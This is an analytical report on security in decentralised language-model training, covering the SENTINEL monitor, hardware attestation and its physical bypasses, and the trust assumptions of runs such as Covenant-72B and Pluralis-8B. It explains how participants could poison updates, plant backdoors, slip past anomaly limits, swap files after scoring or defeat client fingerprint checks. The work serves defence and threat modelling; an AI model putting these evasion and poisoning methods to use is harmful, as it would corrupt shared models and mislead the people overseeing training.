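In pipeline training, a corrupted activation can do serious damage within a few steps, so occasional replays may catch it too late. SENTINEL, a system by Dolatabadi and colleagues, instead checks every message between stages for unusual values.

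Trusted verifiers sit between the stages and keep a moving average of the activations that participants send. If $h_t$ is the average activation across a stage's participants at step $t$, the verifier updates its reference $m$ by

$$m_t = 0.9\, m_{t-1} + 0.1\, h_t.$$

It does the same for the activation gradients, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. It then measures how far each participant's message is from the reference in four ways, including the average difference and the share of entries with the opposite sign.

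The limits adjust as training goes on. The verifier looks at recent honest deviations and finds the range that contains the middle half of them. It flags a message if its deviation differs from the median by more than a set multiple of that range's width, initially 1.5. A participant who exceeds a limit by a factor of 100 is banned at once. Others are banned after five violations, though 100 clean steps in a row cancel one violation. When a verifier catches a bad message, it alerts the later stages so that they don't flag honest participants for errors passed on to them.

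Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise the results as F1 scores consistently above 90%. F1 combines the share of dishonest participants that the system caught with the share of flagged participants who really were dishonest. Many individual attacks did score above 90%, but mixtures of attacks often scored lower:

| Model | F1 | Final loss under attack, with SENTINEL | Final loss without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
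| Llama-3, 0.6 billion weights | 87.8% | 3.831 | 3.821 |
| Llama-4, 0.4 billion weights | 81.8% | 3.617 | 3.628 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1 billion weights | 95.9% | 3.421 | 3.393 |
| Llama-3, 4 billion weights | 79.6% | 3.714 | 3.668 |

In the test with the largest model, which 176 participants trained, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the participants it flagged were attackers. The resulting model was still close to the one trained without attacks. Dolatabadi and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay below the limit can shift the result only by an amount proportional to that limit.

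Some undetected attacks did noticeable harm, however. SENTINEL never caught participants who reversed the sign of their activation gradients or flipped 1% of the signs at random. The final loss was 3.89 in the first case and 3.99 in the second, compared with 3.82 without an attack. The tests covered only attacks meant to disrupt training, so they don't show whether SENTINEL would prevent a backdoor.

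SENTINEL's threat model makes several demanding assumptions:

- The verifiers are honest, and all messages between stages pass through them.
- Honest participants run the first and last stages.
- Everyone is honest during a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments.
- Fewer than half of the participants in each stage are dishonest.

The last assumption is hard to guarantee when stages are small. The main experiments used 16 stages of eight participants and placed exactly two attackers in each stage. If the same 32 attackers were assigned at random, the chance that at least one stage had four or more would be over 80%. Dolatabadi and colleagues' formula for a safe number of attackers provides no guarantee for a pipeline of this shape, because eight participants per stage are too few.

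SENTINEL also doesn't check the weight gradients that participants within a stage average with one another. A federation would need robust aggregation for those.

### Attestation when the owner is the suspect

Trusted hardware in a participant's machine could check the work without exposing private data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built such a system, also called Sentinel, for small devices. A protected recorder logs the path the training program takes and how it uses important values such as the data, weights and gradients. The recorder signs the log with a fresh number from the server, so a participant cannot reuse an old report. The server accepts the update only if the log matches the expected program.

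This system protects against attackers who break into a device through its software. Its threat model assumes that the hardware is sound, and it doesn't directly defend against physical attacks. That is reasonable when the device's owner is honest and worried about hackers, but in an open federation the owner may be the attacker and can take the machine apart.

Large training runs do most of their computation on GPUs, many of which have no protected mode. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a spot check inside the participant's own machine. The GPU does the training, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the same machine secretly picks some steps, recomputes all or part of their gradients, and stops the run if the results differ too much from the GPU's. At the end it issues a certificate. A hospital could use this design without showing its records to an outside verifier. But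 the TEE is much slower than the GPU, so it can check only a few steps, and a single harmful step will probably go undetected.

In 2025, several research teams showed how much these designs depend on keeping the owner away from the hardware. They bypassed the protections of Intel and AMD chips by attaching inexpensive devices to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. Some of the attacks recovered the secret keys that sign attestation reports, which an owner can use to produce a valid report for a program that never ran. Intel and AMD exclude such physical attacks from their threat models, so they never promised to protect against a participant who carries one out.

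Attestation is more useful when someone other than the participant controls access to the machine. A hospital that rents servers from a large cloud company can't easily attach a device to them, but the other members then have to trust the cloud company. A valid attestation report from an anonymous participant's home computer is weak evidence when the reward for cheating is high.

### A correct computation on bad inputs

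Attestation, replays and cryptographic proofs check what a participant did with its inputs, but not whether the inputs were sound. A hospital that relabels tumour scans as healthy before training can pass all three checks. The system by Zhang and colleagues prevents changes to the data once the program loads it, but the hospital can change the data before then.

In federations that pool computing power, a verifier can usually tell which inputs a participant was supposed to use, because the operator publishes a fingerprint of the training text and assigns each participant a part of it. The participant doesn't choose the text, though it may still contain poisoned data.

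A participant with private data can publish a fingerprint of its records before training. This prevents it from switching records later, but doesn't show that they describe real patients. Evidence of that has to come from outside the computation, for example from an auditor who visits the hospital or from scanners that sign the images they produce.

Proof of effort doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In 2001, two Stanford students proposed planting known results in SETI@home's data to catch computers that skipped the work, since those computers would fail to report them. Anderson told Biersdorfer that this would show that a computer had done all its work, but not that its answer was right. Gauntlet's loss-based scoring has the opposite limitation. It measures whether an update helps the model, and others can only infer from that how the participant produced the update.

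## Whom do today's open training runs still trust?

Checks such as Gauntlet's scoring and TOPLOC's activation records reduce the trust an open training run needs, but every run so far still relies on some party that the others can't check. The table compares five projects.

| Run | Who may join | Who selects updates | Who has the whole model | What the system checks | What everyone has to assume |
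|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with at least eight B200 GPUs | A validator | Every participant | Effect on the model's loss, use of assigned text, timing | The validator is honest, and attackers don't fill most of the top places |
| Pluralis-8B | Applicants whom the operator's Authorizer admits | The operator's machines average whatever arrives in time | The operator | Hardware, connection, client software, identity | The operator is honest, and admitted machines keep running the right program |
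| INTELLECT-2 | Outside participants, who generate answers | A verifier using TOPLOC | Every participant | Whether the assigned model processed the answer | The verifier and the machines that train on the answers are honest |
| Psyche Consilience | Participants on an approved list | Software coordinated through the Solana blockchain | Anyone, through published checkpoints | Membership | Approved participants are honest |
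| CrowdGPT | Volunteers who run its client | Not stated in its model card | Every participant | The starting weights | Whoever combines the updates is honest |

### Covenant-72B: trusting the validator

In Covenant-72B, every participant holds the whole model and does its own averaging. Lidin and colleagues describe a round that works roughly as follows:

1. Each participant trains for 20 minutes on its assigned text and compresses the resulting update to less than 1% of its original size.
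2. It uploads the update to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a cloud company, and gives the others access.
3. The validator scores updates with Gauntlet and announces up to 20 participants whose updates count.
4. Everyone downloads the selected updates, scales them relative to their median length, averages them and changes their copy of the model.

Participants therefore don't have to trust an aggregator to calculate the average, but they do have to trust the validator to choose updates fairly. A participant could repeat the loss test on a few updates, but the ratings also depend on random samples and on results from earlier rounds, so an unfair choice would be hard to prove.

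Like the norm bounding described earlier, the scaling prevents one participant from replacing the model with a single enormous update. It doesn't stop an attacker from sending harmful updates of ordinary length in every round.

An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round. Nine attackers would be a majority of 17, and at eight GPUs each they would need 72 B200s. If a B200 rents for \$4 an hour, the attack would cost about \$6,900 a day, less whatever the attackers earn in rewards. That is expensive for a prankster but not for a large company or a government. The attackers would also have to score well enough to be selected.

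Because participants keep updates in their own storage space, one could also upload a good update, wait for the validator to score it, and replace the file before the others download it. The validator can prevent this by publishing a fingerprint of each file it scored, a step that Lidin and colleagues don't mention. Gauntlet's check for late uploads might also expose the swap, but only if it runs again at download time and Cloudflare records upload times correctly. Cloudflare could also stop the run by refusing to serve the files.

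Covenant AI, the company behind the run, kept control of the training plan. When fewer participants joined than expected, it held the learning rate constant for 13,500 training steps. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced each change to the shared model by 35%. Both decisions look sensible, but participants had to accept them to stay in sync with everyone else. The company also prepared and hosted the training text.

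The chat version of the model requires even more trust in Covenant AI, which made it outside the open run by training the finished model on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and instructions. A backdoor added then would not have had to get past Gauntlet or any other participant.

### Pluralis-8B: trusting the operator

Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B between 14 May and 23 June 2026 on 500 billion tokens of public web text. The training system, which Avraham and colleagues call Agora, splits the model into seven pipeline stages, each with several copies on different machines. Contributors could join only the five middle stages. Pluralis ran the first and last stages, on 8 and 16 machines respectively. It also kept four machines in each middle stage, alongside about 12 contributed ones.

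That makes 44 machines for Pluralis and at most about 60 contributed machines at a time. Pluralis's machines at the two ends were powerful, each rated at about 504 trillion operations a second. If Pluralis used the same type in the middle stages, it supplied about 56% of the run's computing power. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that this run "was not decentralized" and needed specific machines of their own, though they want later versions to work without central control.

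Running the first and last stages gives the operator some protection. The last stage calculates the model's loss, so contributors can't falsify that number to hide damage. Pluralis also trained alone for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps. SENTINEL, the monitoring system described in the previous section, requires an honest warm-up and honest first and last stages. But Avraham and colleagues, at least two of whom helped develop SENTINEL, don't include it among the components they describe for Agora.

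Machines within a stage keep their copies of the weights similar by averaging them. They average 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so covering all the weights takes 400 steps. Contributors send their values to Pluralis's machines, which calculate the average and send back the changes. This stops a contributor from falsifying the average, but contributors have to trust Pluralis to calculate it correctly.

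The published algorithm doesn't stop a contributor from sending bad values. It averages contributions, weighted by the number of samples each machine has processed, and has no robust aggregation rule, so one extreme value can move the result as far as its sender likes.

Each machine also counts its own samples, so it can gain influence by overstating the count, as a hospital could with its number of records. A stage takes its next training step once its machines have reported a total of 2,048 samples, so a false report of 2,048 could trigger the step before the honest machines have done much work.

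The operator could guard against both. The programs that send samples to the machines could keep their own counts, and the averaging machines could compare each contribution with the operator's four copies of the same stage. The training text is public, so privacy would not prevent these checks.

### What does a software check prove?

Pluralis relies instead on keeping bad machines out. The Authorizer can test a machine's memory, connection and reachability before admitting it, and verify that it runs an unmodified copy of the client program. Avraham and colleagues say this protects the run from participants who might corrupt gradients or poison the model, but they don't explain how the check works.

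In the simplest version, the client calculates a fingerprint of its own files and sends it to the server. Because the machine's owner controls the program that replies to every server request, they can defeat this check by keeping an untouched copy of the files to fingerprint while a modified copy does the training. Adding a fresh random number to each request prevents the owner from replaying an old reply, but they can still calculate a new one from the untouched copy.

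Remote attestation would be stronger because a chip signs the answer with a key that the owner isn't supposed to have. But Pluralis admitted only consumer graphics cards and one comparable data-centre card, all in machines it didn't control. Even a sound attestation when a machine joins would not show what it runs a week later unless the Authorizer repeated the check.

The Authorizer gives each admitted machine a signed credential that binds its identity to a cryptographic key. Other machines can verify the credential without contacting the Authorizer, and it expires unless the Authorizer renews it. This keeps out machines that were never admitted and lets the operator remove a known offender. The credential proves that the Authorizer once approved the identity, but not that the machine is doing honest work.

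Some of Agora's safeguards also run on the contributor's machine. A client is supposed to shut itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds or finds invalid values in its gradients. These rules work well against faulty machines, but a saboteur would remove them.

The software check still catches outdated versions and accidental changes, and it forces a cheat to do more than edit a settings file. A threat model could reasonably list it as a defence against careless participants, but not against malicious ones.

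### Keeping the weights from participants

Covenant AI published its model's weights, whereas Pluralis wants to build models that no participant can extract in full. If nobody can copy the finished model, users have to pay to use it through the network, and the people who trained it can share the income. Avraham and colleagues therefore describe secrecy as a way to make open participation economically sustainable.

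The summary of Agora states that no single party ever has the full weights. For Pluralis-8B, this was true of contributors but not of the operator, which had machines in every stage and saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps.

Contributors had no access to the first and last stages, so a contributor who collected all five middle stages would have had only 20 of the model's 32 layers. Those layers could still be valuable, because a thief might be able to train replacements for the missing layers for much less than a new model would cost.

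Collecting the middle stages may not have been very hard. The Authorizer assigned each machine to a stage where it was needed. If these assignments were close to random, someone with 6 of the 60 contributor places would have had a 14% chance of getting at least one machine in each of the five stages, and someone with 12 places would have had a 76% chance.

One machine could also have collected all the weights slowly, by leaving and rejoining until it had held every stage. With random placement, this takes about 11 admissions on average. Of the 208 IP addresses that were admitted, 106 were admitted more than once, so a returning machine would not have looked unusual. The machine would not have needed to train, because the Authorizer has new machines download their stage's weights while they wait in the queue.

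Pieces of the model collected on different days fit together less well because training changes the weights in between. *Unextractable Protocol Models*, described earlier, deliberately creates this mismatch by repeatedly transforming the weights at the boundaries between stages. Avraham and colleagues write that the method means weights "can never be extracted", but their description of how they trained Pluralis-8B doesn't include the method. Their claim is also too strong, because an attacker with machines in every stage at the same moment can still extract the weights.

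Keeping the full model secret from contributors makes other checks harder. A Covenant-72B participant can run the whole model, measure its loss and look for strange behaviour. A Pluralis-8B contributor sees only the numbers that pass through a few layers, and must rely on the operator's public dashboard to tell whether training is going well. If the operator stopped halfway, the contributors could not continue, because none of them would have the model's first or last stage.

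### INTELLECT-2, Psyche and CrowdGPT

INTELLECT-2 was a reinforcement learning run by the company Prime Intellect. In *Prime Intellect's Case for Decentralized AI*, defi-kai describes it as an attempt to do this kind of training in a "fully decentralized configuration". That fairly describes where the computing power came from. Participants generated answers, and a verifier used TOPLOC to check that they had run the right model. But the run still depended on trusting whoever operated the verifier, chose the problems and wrote the programs that rewarded correct answers.

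Participants in such a run can submit poisoned answers but can't change the weights arbitrarily. The owners of the machines that turn answers into updates can, so they need to be trustworthy or someone else has to check their machines' work.

Coordinating a training run on a blockchain doesn't necessarily open it to everyone. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the company's Psyche network as infrastructure that "allows anyone to participate", coordinated on the Solana blockchain to resist censorship. But Lidin and colleagues list Psyche's Consilience run, which trained a model with 40 billion weights, as limited to approved participants. These descriptions can both be right, since the first concerns the network's purpose and the second a particular run. In that run, whoever kept the list of approved participants could refuse an applicant, and the blockchain's resistance to censorship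 would not have prevented this.

An approved list of participants is sensible for a first run because it makes Sybil attacks much harder and gives the operator someone to contact when an update looks wrong. But a successful run with approved participants is weak evidence that the same software would hold up if anyone could join.

CrowdGPT is a newer and much smaller project in which volunteers are meant to train a language model together. *Crowd-v1*, the model card for its first release, describes a network with about 657 million weights, all still set to random values. The card explains how to check these starting weights but not how the project will check volunteers' updates.

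Volunteers can verify the starting weights by comparing the file's fingerprint with the one in the project's settings file. This detects a damaged download, but someone who took over the project's page could replace both the file and the fingerprint. Volunteers can also regenerate the weights from the published program and random seed, then compare the result with the file. This would expose such a replacement, as long as the program is genuine and gives identical results on different machines.

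The second method is useful because the card is inconsistent. It gives the number of weights as about 502 million in one place, and its file sizes match that figure instead of 657 million. The project most likely enlarged the vocabulary and didn't update the rest of the page, since the same design would have roughly 502 million weights with an older vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

Neither method helps after the first round of training. From then on, the weights depend on what volunteers send and how the project combines it.

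### Who controls payments and upgrades?

Covenant AI built its business on Bittensor, the blockchain that paid Covenant-72B's participants. The company's *Checkpoint-One* lists three of its platforms on Bittensor, for training models, renting computing power and reinforcement learning. Covenant AI left in April 2026, a month after the Covenant-72B report, alleging that Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, had effective control of a supposedly decentralised network. Steeves denied it. The two sides had worked closely together, and Steeves is a co-author of the paper that introduced Gauntlet.

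Lui and Sun's study of Bittensor, described earlier, found stake heavily concentrated in a few wallets. A small group could therefore plausibly control important decisions, but the study doesn't show who owned the wallets or whether Steeves had the control that Covenant AI alleged.

Designers can learn from the dispute regardless of who was right. The report on Covenant-72B discusses dishonest participants at length but treats the blockchain as a service that coordinates participants. If one person or a small group can change the payments or the rules, they can affect the run without submitting an update.

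Payments determine who takes part. At the \$4 per GPU-hour assumed above, eight B200s cost \$768 a day. A participant running them makes a profit if the reward is \$1,000 a day, but loses \$268 a day if it falls to \$500, and will probably leave. Attackers who want to damage the model may stay. Suppose a round has 16 honest participants and 4 attackers. If lower payments drive away 12 of the honest ones, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 50% without anyone breaking the scoring system. The system's main assumption then no longer holds, and no aggregation rule can handle that share of attackers without outside information.

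Whoever controls upgrades to the network has even broader power. Bittensor changed how it values its subnets in February 2025, which shows that the rules for dividing rewards can change while projects depend on them. In the earlier Gauntlet run, the validator with the most stake chose whose updates to include, so a change in how the network counts stake could have given a different party control of the model.

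A threat model can treat each of these powers like any other capability of an attacker:

| Power | What its holder could do | A promise that would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting payments | Drive participants away or favour its own | Changes take effect only after 30 days' notice |
| Changing the network's rules | Replace the validator or alter who may register | Five of seven independent organisations must approve |
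| Updating the client program | Run harmful code on every participant's machine | Anyone can read the code and confirm that the program was built from it |
| Hosting the files | Delay the run or withhold updates | A second company keeps copies |

These promises need the same scrutiny as the rest of the threat model. Seven organisations provide little protection if one person controls five of them, and 30 days' notice is useless to a participant who has no alternative.

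Participants are in a better position if they can leave and take the work with them. Covenant AI released intermediate and final checkpoints under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, so the model didn't depend on the company's relationship with Bittensor. Contributors to a project that keeps its weights secret don't have this protection, and they should want to know in advance who decides what happens to the model after a dispute.

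### What have the organisers disclosed about attacks?

The reports on Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B contain detailed figures on speed and participation but very little on attacks.

In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had them accepted. Lidin and colleagues explain that Gauntlet filters out submissions that look poor or dishonest, such as suspected copies, but don't say how many it rejected for each reason. The limit of 20 per round explains only some of the rejections, because on average about three of the 20 places stayed empty. The rest could reflect slow connections, faulty software, laziness or sabotage, and each would call for a different response.

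Pluralis-8B received 3,334,054 requests to join from 612 internet addresses and accepted 695 of those requests. Most of the rejected requests came when the run was full, and another 10.5% were malformed. Avraham and colleagues group modified clients with outdated clients, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens in a remaining category of less than 0.5%. That category could hold up to about 17,000 requests, and anywhere from none to nearly all of them might have come from modified clients. A modified client that passed the check would not appear in these figures.

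Pluralis tested how Agora copes with failure. In experiments with a smaller model, some machines stopped responding or disconnected during averaging, and a few kept failing in every round without shutting down. Training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed the averaging, and recovered after the faulty machines were gone. During the live run, many contributors left at once around step 40,000, and the loss returned to its previous course within a few thousand steps.

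These experiments are good tests of availability. They also suggest that a few saboteurs might be enough to slow a stage down, since three silent machines out of 16 reduce participation to 81%. But none of the machines sent harmful values that looked plausible, so the results don't show whether Agora can protect the model's integrity.

The finished models' benchmark scores don't fill this gap. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model of similar size. This shows that the training worked and that nobody ruined the model. It doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, because the test doesn't contain an attacker's secret trigger.

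Mild sabotage would be hard to notice too. Pluralis compared its run with a conventional one on the same data for about 27,000 steps, and the conventional model did slightly better throughout. Avraham and colleagues attribute the difference to varied hardware, incomplete averaging and machines joining and leaving. They are probably right, but a contributor who slowed training a little would have produced the same difference. Covenant-72B was compared only with models trained on different text.

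It is also possible that nobody tried very hard to attack Covenant-72B. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, described it as a model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but looks a little old-fashioned in 2026. A criminal has little reason to spend thousands of dollars a day on a backdoor in a model that few businesses will use. The incentive would be much greater for a model that banks or governments relied on.

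Organisers could get better evidence by planting their own attackers. A small team would join under ordinary identities, try to insert harmless backdoors without telling the people who run the defences, and publish every attempt. If the defences caught all of 20 independent attempts, the organisers could be 95% confident of catching at least 86% of attacks of that kind. They would still not know whether the defences catch attacks the team hadn't thought of. Before releasing the model, they would also need to remove any backdoor that got through.
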